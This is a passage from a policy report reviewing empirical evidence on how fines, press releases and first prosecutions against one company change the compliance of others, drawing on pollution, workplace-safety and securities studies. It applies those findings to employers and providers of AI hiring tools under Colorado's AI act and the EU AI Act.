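Real managers may not reason like this. Thornton and colleagues chose eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in 2000, then telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and states. Only 42 percent of respondents recognized the case from their own industry. Of those who guessed the fine, 68 percent guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

Respondents had a general sense that companies get punished. About 89 percent could recall at least one fine against another company, and 63 percent said they had ever done something in response to a penalty elsewhere. Most often they had reviewed their environmental programs, but 32 percent said they had installed new equipment. These answers are self-reported and could refer to any past case. Thornton and colleagues estimate that between 10 and 20 percent acted in response to the case in the survey.

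In the Bayesian example, a case raises the company's estimate of the risk, and the higher estimate leads it to spend. The survey found little sign that cases lead companies to act by raising their risk estimates. Respondents who could describe specific cases were more likely to have acted, but knowing about more cases was generally not associated with a higher estimate of the risk. Respondents who gave a higher chance of detection or a fine were also not significantly more likely to have acted.

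Thornton and colleagues think that cases work mainly as reminders and reassurance. News of a penalty prompts a manager to check that staff are following existing procedures. It also reassures compliant companies that competitors who break the rules are sometimes punished. The survey results fit this explanation but did not test it rigorously. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004), a related study based on interviews, found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than individual cases.

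The Bayesian example may still fit a new AI law better than it fits pollution law in 2000. The typical respondent already put the chance of detecting a serious violation at 70 percent, so one more case could not raise that estimate much. An employer facing an AI act that nobody has enforced probably starts with a much lower estimate. It may also have no procedures yet, in which case enforcement against another company could not remind it of them.

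### More cases or bigger fines?

Becker's model implies that companies' attitudes to risk determine whether the probability or the severity of punishment deters them more, and the evidence is mixed. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in which the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity, which suggests that those offenders liked risk. But in a laboratory experiment by Friesen (2012), *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, making a punishment more severe deterred participants more than an equivalent increase in its probability. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2012) gave environmental managers hypothetical scenarios and found them about equally sensitive to both.

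In a 2014 working paper, Earnhart and Friesen compared the actual monthly discharges of 406 large American chemical plants from 1996 to 2001 with the limits in their permits. They measured the certainty of sanctions by how often other large chemical plants in the same state had received federal sanctions over the previous twelve months, and severity by the average cost of each sanction. They also looked separately at each plant's own sanctions.

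They found that the certainty and severity of sanctions reinforce each other. When sanctions on other plants were both frequent and large, increasing either certainty or severity reduced pollution, and certainty had the larger effect. When sanctions were small, greater certainty was followed by more pollution. This happened in about 70 percent of the monthly observations, while greater certainty reduced pollution in only 10 percent. Larger sanctions on other plants reduced pollution in 31 percent of observations and had no significant effect in the rest.

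Besides the idea that the danger has passed, Earnhart and Friesen suggest that weak penalties may make managers less willing to obey the law for its own sake. A manager who complied out of a sense of duty may start to weigh the benefits of a violation against the small penalty.

This finding needs some caution because it depends on measuring certainty by sanctions. Earnhart and Friesen found no significant effects when they used inspections, as earlier studies had done. The average plant was also discharging about 68 percent less than its permit allowed, so plants that polluted more were often still complying, but by a smaller margin. Earnhart and Friesen's article of the same name (2023) reports the same overall pattern.

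Broader reviews give little support to relying on punishment alone. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies and found mixed evidence on punitive sanctions, though the quality of the research was generally low. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred offending by companies, and even that result varied between types of study. Both reviews found more consistent effects when authorities combined several kinds of measure. The Denver employer would therefore probably have more reason to act if the attorney general followed the bank's case with inquiries at other employers than if the bank's fine had been twice as large.

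## Fines and publicity in pollution control and workplace safety

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether fining one company makes others more careful, because a manager may run a plant more carefully after hearing about a competitor's fine even if he can't remember the amount. In pollution control and workplace safety, plants must report their discharges and inspectors record violations, so researchers can look at what companies did.

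### One fine and the other paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. Each mill's permit limited discharges of suspended solids and of organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water as it breaks down. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so violations appear in the data even when no inspector visited and no penalty followed.

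The data run from 1988 to 1996 and cover 23 regulatory authorities, most of them state agencies. The authorities carried out 2,132 inspections and the mills reported 423 violations, but the authorities imposed only 24 fines. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. Just over 2 percent of mills were in violation in an average month, although nearly half broke a limit at least once.

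To separate a fine's effect on the fined mill from its effect on other mills, Shimshack and Ward recorded, for each mill in each month, whether the authority had fined any mill in the state during the previous twelve months and whether it had fined that particular mill. A fined mill counts under both measures, so the second captures only the extra effect of being fined oneself. In effect, the method compares a mill's record in the year after a fine with the same mill's record at other times, allowing for factors such as the season and recent inspections.

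In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by 64 percent through the effect shared by all mills in the state. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the statewide reduction only to 67 percent, and that extra effect was not statistically significant. The other mills therefore responded almost as strongly as the fined one. In a state with ten mills and a 2 percent monthly violation rate per mill, one fine would prevent roughly 1.5 of the 2.4 or so violations expected in a year, mostly at mills that had not been fined.

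The size of the fine seems to have mattered less than whether there was one. A fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by about 0.11 percent, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7 percent. That figure is rough because much of it comes from comparing years with and without a fine. A $48,000 fine is small for a large paper mill, but Shimshack and Ward suggest that a fine may also bring bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator.

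Milder sanctions had no detectable effect. The authorities issued 44 formal orders and notices over water pollution, and neither the mills that received them nor the other mills in the state had significantly fewer violations afterwards. The estimate for other mills is precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of a fine. An additional inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill, but by much less than a fine, and most of the reduction had disappeared by the second year.

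This is discouraging for Colorado's cure periods, because a warning to fix a violation is more like one of these formal notices than a fine.

### Did the fines cause the improvement?

If a regulator fines a mill after an unusual run of violations, violations might have fallen even without the fine. Shimshack and Ward found that such runs faded within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Most runs would therefore have ended before the fine arrived, so they are less likely to explain a drop in violations after it.

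A broader change at the regulator is harder to rule out. A new agency head might fine one mill, telephone the others and push them all to fix their equipment. The mills would then be reacting to the whole campaign. Thornton and colleagues' estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of facilities acted on a particular case is also hard to reconcile with a fall of almost two-thirds. Both results could be right if the few mills at risk of violating their permits paid the most attention to fines.

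Fear of a fine could also make a mill lie about its discharges. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference between the violation rates mills reported with and without an inspector present, including in the year after a fine. Employees have a reason to report honestly, since they risk prison for falsifying reports, while the mill pays the fine for an ordinary violation. A more basic weakness is that the estimate depends on 24 fines by eight authorities.

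The effect also faded. In the second year after a fine, the estimated reduction in violations was 27 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the Bayesian example, in which a quiet year lowers a company's estimate of the risk. A regulator that makes an example of one company every five years would probably get little benefit in most of those years.

### Mills that were already within the limit

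In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2007, published in 2008) found that even mills discharging a third of what their permits allowed cut their discharges after another mill in the state was fined. They followed 251 mills in 28 states from 1990 to 2004, excluding 1997. The average mill discharged less than 40 percent of the organic waste its permit allowed and about 30 percent of the solids. In the year after such a fine, discharges fell by about 6 percent for organic waste and 8 percent for solids.

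Cleaner mills contributed to this reduction too. Shimshack and Ward found reductions at all four points they examined in the range from cleaner to dirtier mills, though these tended to be larger among the dirtier ones. Even at the 90th percentile, mills discharged only about 75 percent of their limit for organic waste and 62 percent for solids. A nationwide trend doesn't seem to explain the reduction, because the effect almost disappeared when Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines among mills in the same months.

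This is probably because a mill cannot fully control what it discharges. Mills break down their waste with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, and many treatment basins are outdoors, exposed to the weather. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the limit. A mill that becomes more worried about fines therefore has a reason to leave a wider margin below the limit.

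Shimshack and Ward tested this by estimating each mill's risk of an accidental violation. After a fine, organic waste fell more at mills with a higher risk of an organic waste violation. Solids also fell more at those mills, but they did not fall more at mills with a higher risk of a solids violation. Solids seem to have fallen partly because the treatment that removes organic waste also removes them.

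The companies in Calfee and Craswell's model don't know exactly what the legal standard is, whereas the mills knew the standard but could not be sure of meeting it. An AI deployer may have both problems, because its tool's error rate can change with each new group of applicants even if the standard stays the same.

Cleaner water benefits people downstream, but the mills pay for it. Resources' *Improving Clean Water Act Enforcement* says the extra pollution reductions may bring large net benefits if the standards aren't already too tight. It also suggests publicizing fines so that they have their full effect on other plants.

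A regulator with little money also has to decide whom to threaten. In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) study large industrial dischargers and estimate that an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when directed at companies that rarely break the rules as when directed at frequent violators. Frequent violators responded more to an equal increase in the threat, but the regulator has to keep sanctioning them, which uses up its budget, while it seldom has to sanction the others.

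Shimshack and Ward don't claim that this result holds outside water pollution. If it does, Colorado's plan to concentrate on "egregious and intentional" violations could be a poor use of a very small budget, since ordinary employers would see little threat to themselves.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Publicity can punish a company separately from the fine. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) measured the effect of publicity using a policy of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States.

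In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Only about 1 percent of inspections led to penalties that large. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the policy, so other employers could learn about it only from the coverage or from someone who had seen it.

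The publicized workplaces were among the worst violators, so comparing their neighbors with employers elsewhere would be misleading. Johnson instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA is more likely to publicize the larger penalty. Johnson found that workplaces on either side of the cutoff did not differ significantly in union presence, earlier inspections or earlier violations.

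Johnson compared other employers in the same sector within 5 kilometers of these workplaces. Over the next three years, those near a workplace just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than those near one just below it. But OSHA's offices followed the policy loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson therefore divided 0.40 by 0.24 to estimate the effect of an actual press release, which was about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. This is a 73 percent reduction from the average of 2.3 among employers near workplaces below the cutoff.

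The estimated effect in Johnson's online appendix was smaller over larger areas. The percentages here are each estimate divided by the comparison group's average.

| Other employers in the same sector | Fewer violations per inspection | Percentage fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73 percent figure is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or anything from a fall of about a fifth to no violations at all. The evidence that publicity improved compliance is much stronger than the evidence that it cut violations by about three-quarters.

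Johnson also calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), the calculation starts from about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles, or 50 kilometers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. With a 30 percent fall from the press release, these rounded figures give a similar answer:

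311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194

The number of inspections that match the effect of a press release depends heavily on how far that effect reaches. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* counted only workplaces within 5 kilometers and arrived at a minimum of 40. Press releases can't replace inspections, though, because OSHA has nothing to publicize until it inspects.

Some of the checks in the draft make the basic result more convincing. Two OSHA regions had used the $40,000 cutoff for years before 2009. Compliance improved near workplaces above the cutoff in those regions, but not in regions without the policy. Publicity could also change which workplaces have accidents or complaints, and so which ones OSHA inspects, but the result was almost unchanged when Johnson looked only at inspections OSHA had planned in advance.

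Serious accidents also fell, so employers were doing more than improving their paperwork. In the draft, a penalty above the cutoff led nearby employers in the same sector to have 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers over three years, a fall of 47 percent.

The effect of publicity showed no clear sign of fading over three years, unlike the effect of the paper-mill fines. This may be because a guardrail keeps working after a manager has forgotten the news story, while a mill's treatment plant needs constant attention.

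The draft found no effect on employers in other sectors, even nearby ones. A penalty against a bank might therefore do little to change the conduct of a Denver employer in another industry. AI hiring tools may be an exception, because employers in different industries can use the same software under the same law.

Inspections without this kind of publicity seem to have less effect on other companies. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* did not detect any effect of OSHA inspections on injury rates at other companies, but the rate of injuries that kept employees off work fell by 7.7 percent at the inspected company's other sites in the same region. People within a company evidently hear about an inspection without a press release, but competitors may not.

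### What the employers feared

A press release could give employers information about the regulator, leading them to expect an inspection. Publicity could also act as an additional penalty, if employers fear the reaction to being the next to appear in the newspaper.

Johnson's main evidence for the second explanation comes from comparing places where unions were more and less common. In counties where they were relatively common, a press release reduced violations by about 75 percent among employers in the same sector within 10 kilometers, while the estimated effect was almost exactly zero where they were less common. Press releases also had no detectable effect in "right-to-work" states, where workers can decline to pay union dues even if a union contract covers them, but reduced violations by about 68 percent in other states.

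Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Workers who read about dangerous conditions can leave or demand repairs or higher pay, and their demands are more effective where unions are strong. Employers without a union may also improve conditions to keep one out.

Another possible explanation is that a press release is a more believable warning of an inspection in areas with many unions. Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, found that OSHA inspects a workplace more often after its workers vote to unionize. Right-to-work states may also differ from the rest in other ways that affect how employers treat safety.

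Johnson tested whether employers were using press releases to learn which rules OSHA cared about. If they were, they would have focused on preventing the kinds of violation found at the publicized workplace. Those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection, which Johnson takes as evidence against this kind of learning. But the publicized kinds were less common initially, so they fell by about 25 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the others. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether that difference is real, so some employers may have been learning about OSHA's priorities.

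Workplaces named in press releases already knew that OSHA was willing to penalize them. If they improved more than workplaces with nearly the same penalty but no press release, fear of publicity is a better explanation than new information about OSHA. Johnson found a larger improvement at the publicized workplaces, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when he excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents.

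The Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, also reports two anecdotes. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about press releases than fines, and a flavoring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicized its violations.

Publicity works only if people hear about a violation and can act on it. Press releases reduced violations more in areas served by smaller newspapers, which were more likely to cover them. Among employers 5 to 50 kilometers from the one named in the release, violations fell by about 47 percent where the main newspaper had a low national circulation and 26 percent where it had a high one. The American Economic Association points out that the decline of unions and local news could weaken the policy of publicizing violations.

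Job applicants are a weak audience by this standard, because they rarely know one another or have a union to represent them. A news story is probably a bigger threat to the provider of a screening tool, whose large customers can switch to another provider.

### When a competitor's fine brings in business

Enforcement can also make some companies behave worse. Suppose a regulator fines a paper mill, and the mill slows production while it repairs its treatment plant. Its customers may buy from other mills, which then produce more paper and discharge more waste. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2018) examines strategic interactions in regulation and product markets.

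Whether pollution rises at a competing mill depends on how much business it gains and how much it cuts its discharges per ton in response to the fine. If its output rises by 6 percent and it cuts discharges per ton by 7 percent, its total discharges fall by about 1.4 percent. With the same cut, they would rise only if output grew by more than about 7.5 percent. The fine provides no information about regulators in other states, so a mill in another state may make no cuts. If it makes none and gains the same business, its discharges rise by 6 percent.

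Shimshack and Ward's estimates for other mills in the same state already reflect any business those mills gained. But they don't count additional pollution in other states, so the national benefit could be smaller than the state's. This is more likely after an order to halt production than after a $48,000 fine, which would hardly affect how much paper a large mill makes.

Similarly, if a regulator bans a provider's AI tool for screening job applicants, employers may switch to a competing tool that nobody has tested. Applicants are better off only if the replacement is fairer or the competitor improves it because it fears its own tool will be banned next.

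### Known limits and a familiar regulator

The paper mills' permits set numerical limits, and the regulator had to inspect the mills at least once a year, but they did not know how likely it was to fine them. Their response to fines is therefore good evidence that a case can change what companies believe about enforcement. It is much weaker evidence about cases that also reveal what the law requires, because a company that learns it has been too cautious might spend less.

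The mills also had little reason to wait. Shimshack and Ward's 2018 paper notes that plants can usually improve their compliance quickly through training, maintenance and better operation, without spending much on new equipment. A mill that pays for extra maintenance can stop the next year, while a coal plant that has installed a scrubber can't undo the expense. The results are therefore more relevant to a deployer deciding whether to give its reviewers more time than to one deciding whether to buy an expensive compliance system for a law that may change.

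OSHA's rules were also settled, although there were hundreds of them and many employers may not have known them all. Its position was closer to an AI regulator's in that employers rarely saw an inspector. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 percent of the workplaces they covered. Such employers could have learned a lot from a single news story, and the same may be true of deployers that have never seen anyone enforce an AI law.

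But a mill had to reduce its reported discharges to avoid a fine. An employer that hears about a penalty might test its tool, or it might avoid testing because a bad result would give a regulator evidence against it.

The mills also started from an unusually good position, with about 98 percent of them in compliance in an average month. Most already had working treatment plants and needed only to run them more carefully. If half of Colorado's deployers had no way for a rejected applicant to get a human review, a single fine would be unlikely to bring two-thirds of them into compliance within a year, because they would first have to build a review process.

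## First prosecutions and published orders in financial regulation

The paper mills had dealt with their regulators for years, but an employer covered by Colorado's AI act will face an attorney general who has never enforced it. Insider-trading laws are a closer comparison, because many countries passed one and then prosecuted nobody for years. Insider trading means buying or selling shares using important information that the public doesn't have, as when an executive buys shares the day before the company announces a takeover.

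### The first insider-trading prosecution

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, asked regulators and stock exchanges in all 103 countries with stock markets when their country had adopted an insider-trading law and when it had first prosecuted someone. By the end of 1998, 87 countries had a law but only 38 had enforced it. All 22 developed countries had a law, and 18 had enforced it. Among the 81 emerging markets, 65 had a law and 20 had enforced it.

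They then examined each country's cost of equity, the yearly return investors require for holding its companies' shares. Investors who expect insiders to profit at their expense pay less for shares, so companies have to offer a higher return to raise money.

The main test used monthly returns from 55 stock markets between 1969 and 1998 to compare each country before and after the change. It allowed for market risk, exchange rates, how actively investors traded and whether the country had opened its market to foreigners. The cost of equity did not change significantly after a country passed a law, but it was about 7 percentage points a year lower after the first prosecution. Adding a rough control for other shareholder rights did not change this result.

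That is a very large effect. At a cost of equity of 20 percent, investors would pay $5 for a share that earns them $1 a year forever, and at 13 percent they would pay about $7.70. Bhattacharya and Daouk admit that the figure may look unrealistic but note that emerging markets typically returned 18 to 28 percent a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 13 percentage points.

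They also estimated a fall of about 6 points using dividends in 38 countries, and of only 0.3 points using bankers' ratings of the creditworthiness of 97 countries, though the second estimate counts only the part of the effect that works through the ratings. The main result remained statistically significant under a method that does not treat countries as independent of one another, but the dividend result did not.

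It is less clear that the first prosecution matters more than later ones. Bhattacharya and Daouk argue that it does, because it shows that the chance of another prosecution is no longer zero, but they had a full history of prosecutions for only three countries. A footnote in *The World Price of Insider Trading* reports a fall of 2.9 percent after the first prosecution in those countries, which is not statistically significant and is only about 25 percent larger than the fall after the second.

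Bhattacharya and Daouk are reluctant to say that prosecutions caused the fall. A country's credit rating also tended to rise after its first prosecution. They saw no direct link between the two and suspect that both reflect how attractive the market had become to outside investors, which they could not observe. A government that wants foreign money might prosecute an insider, improve its courts and reform its banks at about the same time.

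### What the cost of equity leaves out

The cost of equity is a poor measure of compliance because it depends on what investors believe. It could fall if investors thought the market had become safer, even though insiders traded as much as before. It could also stay the same if insiders traded less but investors didn't notice.

Fernandes and Ferreira (2007), in *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, studied first enforcement in 48 countries from 1980 to 2003 and asked whether share prices came to reflect more information about individual companies. Prices did so in developed markets but not significantly in emerging ones, where Bhattacharya and Daouk had found most of the fall in the cost of equity. The apparent effect of enforcement therefore depends heavily on the measure used. Fernandes and Ferreira also found a lower cost of equity after enforcement. They suggest that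 enforcement in emerging markets made some private information public, which reduced outsiders' disadvantage without increasing the total information in prices.

The evidence on insiders' behavior is better. *Becker Meets Kyle* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019) uses more than 5,000 illegal trades in 840 companies, drawn from cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When the legal risk rose, for example after the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, insiders placed fewer large trades. They also became more cautious when more people searched Google for "illegal insider trading". The precedent set by *United States v. Newman*, a 2014 court ruling that narrowed the law, led insiders who had no part in the case to trade larger amounts, which the SEC did not want.

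Insiders also acted on fewer but more valuable tips when the risk rose. This kind of deterrence removes the least profitable violations first. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (2023) reports the same pattern in 530 SEC investigations. Both papers cover only people the SEC pursued, so they can't show how many others gave up insider trading altogether.

### How an unenforced law could do harm

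Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, go further and argue that an unenforced law can be worse than having none. Their argument needs two conditions:

1. The law solves a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back from some action, but each gains by taking it whatever the others do.
2. Some people obey the law even though nobody enforces it, perhaps on principle, because they fear what others will think or because they dislike risk.

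Without a law, everyone takes the action and everyone is equally badly off. When a law exists but is not enforced, people who obey it lose the protection the action gave them, while others keep taking it. Bhattacharya and Daouk compare this to a gun ban that only law-abiding people follow.

In their model of insider trading, a share turns out to be worth $1 more or $1 less than expected. Let γ be the number of insiders for each ordinary trader, q the chance that an insider's information is right and f the fraction of insiders who would break an unenforced law. A company that sells new shares has to accept a discount, because buyers worry that they are trading against insiders:

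Discount with no law = (2q − 1) × γ/(1 + γ)

Discount with an unenforced law = fγ/(1 + fγ)

Suppose insiders are as numerous as ordinary traders and their information is right 60 percent of the time. With no law, they all trade and the discount is 10 cents. If an unenforced law makes half of them stop, the others find it worthwhile to pay for perfect information, and the discount rises to 33 cents even though fewer insiders are trading. If only one insider in ten ignored the law, the discount would be about 9 cents, and the unenforced law would be slightly better than none.

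The result depends on an assumption about how much insiders trade. In the model, each insider trades one share when there is no law but two under an unenforced law. Suppose perfect information costs $1. With no law, it raises an insider's profit by 80 cents, from 10 cents to 90 cents, so insiders don't buy it. Under the unenforced law, it adds $1.33, so they do. If the remaining insiders still traded one share each, it would add only 67 cents, and they would not buy it. A different price would not restore the result, because any price low enough for insiders to buy under the unenforced law would also be low enough for them to buy with no law.

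The evidence comes from the same 55 markets. This time Bhattacharya and Daouk tried to account for the possibility that a country's cost of equity, or the quality of its institutions, affects whether it passes and enforces a law. The cost of equity rose in emerging markets after they passed an insider-trading law they did not enforce, but did not change significantly in developed countries. After such a law, it rose in more corrupt countries and fell in less corrupt ones, as the model predicts if fewer people obey unenforced laws where corruption is common. Three other stand-ins for the number of law-abiding investors, including a survey measure of trust, gave no significant results.

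The estimate is so large that it is hard to believe. Once any expectation of enforcement has faded, it implies a rise of about 2.7 percentage points a month in emerging markets, or more than 30 points a year. The simplest test implies about 12 points a year, which is still large. The direction could be right, but these numbers can't be used to judge how much harm an unenforced law does. Some evidence also suggests that laws can help by themselves. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* reports that countries with stricter laws generally have more accurate share prices and more active trading, though such countries may also have better courts.

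### Would companies that comply early with an AI law lose?

Bhattacharya and Daouk say that their argument does not apply to pollution laws, because a factory does not protect itself from its neighbors' pollution by polluting. Most of the Denver employer's safeguards are like pollution controls in this respect. If other employers never reread rejected applications, their applicants are harmed, and the Denver employer would not protect itself by dropping its own review. It may resent paying for a review that its rivals skip, but that is an ordinary cost of compliance. Its review also gives rivals no reason to treat their own applicants worse.

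An unenforced AI law would therefore probably leave applicants no worse off than having no law, and it would help those who apply to employers that obey it. The main exception is that applicants who wrongly believe the law guarantees a fair process may not ask for a human review or question a rejection.

The argument fits AI providers better. Suppose two providers each earn $5 million a year from untested screening tools. If both tested their tools, employers would trust the tools more, and each provider would earn $6 million after paying for the tests. If only one tests, it has to raise its price and loses customers, so it earns $2.5 million while the other earns $6.5 million. These invented figures meet the first condition.

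If a law requires testing but nobody enforces it, and only one provider obeys, that provider's profit falls by half and the two providers' combined profit falls from $10 million to $9 million. The other provider's untested tool gains customers, so it screens more applicants than before the law. In this case the law could leave both the provider that obeyed it and some applicants worse off.

This happens only if customers can't tell a tested tool from an untested one, or don't care. Enforcement against companies that lie about their products, such as the SEC's cases over false claims about AI, would therefore help the careful provider. A provider deciding whether to comply early should find out what its customers can verify and how likely the regulator is to act.

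### Companies that watch the SEC

Studies of American companies examine second movers more directly. In *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) looked at how companies reported their profits after the SEC or a group of shareholders took action against another company in the same industry. The study covered 474 SEC actions and 1,111 class actions, according to Stoll Berne's *Study Finds Class Actions Deter Financial Wrongdoing*.

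They measured discretionary accruals. Accruals are amounts that a company counts as profit before it receives the cash, or as a cost before it pays. The discretionary part is what researchers can't explain by the company's ordinary business, and an unusually high figure may mean managers are inflating profits.

After an action, the average company in the industry reduced these accruals by 14 to 22 percent of its average return on assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets and a typical profit of $50 million, that would lower reported profit by $7 million to $11 million. But isolated cases had no effect on other companies, so Jennings and colleagues conclude that changing those companies' behavior probably takes repeated enforcement.

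This seems to conflict with the large fall in the cost of equity after a single prosecution. One explanation, as in the Bayesian example, is that American companies already know the SEC brings cases, so they learn much less from another one than investors learn from the first case in a country that has never enforced its law.

Choi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023), in *Enforcement Waves and Spillovers*, found a similar pattern in share prices. They studied 1,286 SEC and Justice Department actions over financial reporting from 1978 to 2015, a quarter of which fell into 27 waves, each within one industry. The first company in a wave lost an average of 19.3 percent of its value on the day its misconduct became public. Other companies in the industry lost 0.30 percent that day, or $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. By the end of a wave, a newly exposed company lost 13.2 percent, and the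 effect on other companies in the industry was close to zero.

The later cases were as serious as the early ones. Investors had already marked down the later targets as the wave of cases went on, and over the year ending with the announcement, early and late targets lost about the same amount, between 31 and 32 percent. Investors evidently treat one company's case as news about its competitors, but this doesn't show whether the competitors' managers act on it.

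Choi and colleagues' results also complicate the finding on accruals. They found that waves of cases tend to follow periods when many companies in an industry break the reporting rules. If inflated profits were about to become less common anyway, accruals would fall after a wave even if nobody had paid attention to the cases. Jennings and colleagues found the reduction in different subperiods between 1976 and 2006, so one unusual episode can't explain it, but the same cycle could have occurred many times.

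### Better conduct or better wording

The SEC also has a much milder tool, the comment letter. Its staff review companies' filings and write to ask for explanations or improvements, and the SEC later publishes the letters. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, compared the wording of the risk section in annual reports from one year to the next at companies that had received no letter.

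These companies rewrote more of the section if the SEC had commented on the disclosures of the industry leader, a close rival or many others in the industry. After a letter to the leader, they also included more details specific to their own business, and those that did so were less likely to receive a letter about the section. So milder action can influence other companies, unlike the formal notices that had no detectable effect on the paper mills. But rewriting a paragraph costs much less than cleaning wastewater, and a company can describe a risk more accurately without reducing it.

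Publication matters partly because advisers can pass the lessons on. Bills and colleagues found that the lessons of a comment letter spread among companies in the same industry that used the same office of an audit firm. Employers that share a law firm or a software vendor may learn about AI enforcement in a similar way. Publication can also put pressure on the company that received the letter. Cong, Li and colleagues, in *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, found that companies said more about their climate risks after receiving letters about climate change in 2021 and 2022. The increase was larger at companies whose share price fell further when the SEC published the letter.

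Changes in how companies report profits fall somewhere between changes in wording and changes in conduct. A company that stops inflating its accruals gives investors more honest accounts, but its managers can still hit a profit target by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These steps change what the company does and may harm it. *The Switch Up* found that companies that had received a comment letter, and whose profits had just met or narrowly beaten a target, relied less on accruals and more on these real changes for at least two years. Blackburne, who studied SEC investigations completed between 2000 and 2016, likewise concludes that managers expect the SEC to worry more about accruals than about real changes.

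Closer supervision can change conduct in ways the regulator did not ask for. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* compared companies affected by a 2007 SEC reorganization with unaffected companies. The affected companies spent less on research, innovated less and had less volatile share prices. These effects were concentrated at companies whose managers had more reason to worry about their careers. An AI deployer under similar pressure might drop a useful tool instead of testing it.

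The financial studies measure such different things that their results don't fit on one scale.

| Study | What changed | Size | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002 | Cost of equity after a first prosecution | Down about 7 points a year, or 0.3 using credit ratings | Treated as permanent |
| Jennings and colleagues | Discretionary accruals at other companies | Down by 14–22% of average return on assets, but no effect from isolated cases | Seen in different periods, with no duration for a single case |
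| Choi and colleagues | Other companies' share prices | Down 0.30% on the day of the first case | Smaller with later cases in the wave |
| Brown and colleagues | Wording of other companies' risk disclosures | More rewriting and more specific detail | Measured the following year |
| *The Switch Up* | How letter recipients managed their profits | Fewer accruals, more real changes | At least two years |

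None of these studies shows that a single case improves other companies' conduct for years. Bhattacharya and Daouk's main test treats a country as having enforced its law in every year after the first prosecution, so it could not detect an effect that faded, as that of the paper-mill fines did. The longest-lasting result in the table, from *The Switch Up*, concerns companies that received a letter themselves, and part of that result is that they switched to something the SEC was less likely to notice. OSHA's press releases about dangerous workplaces remain better evidence of lasting change, because serious accidents fell as well as violations.

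Companies seem to change first whatever the regulator can see most easily. Under Colorado's act, that would be the notices and explanations that employers send to applicants. The attorney general can simply read those, but would have to investigate to find out whether anyone actually rereads the rejected applications. After a first case, the Denver employer might therefore rewrite its rejection letters within weeks and leave its review process unchanged.

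## Postponed and rewritten AI rules

Even without an enforcement case, a company can lose the return on early preparation if lawmakers postpone the deadline or change what the law requires. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, while Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced most of its duties.

### Sixteen more months in Europe

Consider a hypothetical retailer in Lyon that sorts CVs with software, which the European Commission lists among the high-risk uses of AI. Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a deployer like this to:

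- follow the provider's instructions for using the system;
- assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure the data it enters are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the provider and the regulator if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
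- tell its workers before using such a system on them, and tell applicants that it is using one.

Article 27 also requires an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, but mainly from public bodies, companies that provide public services, lenders that score credit, and life and health insurers.

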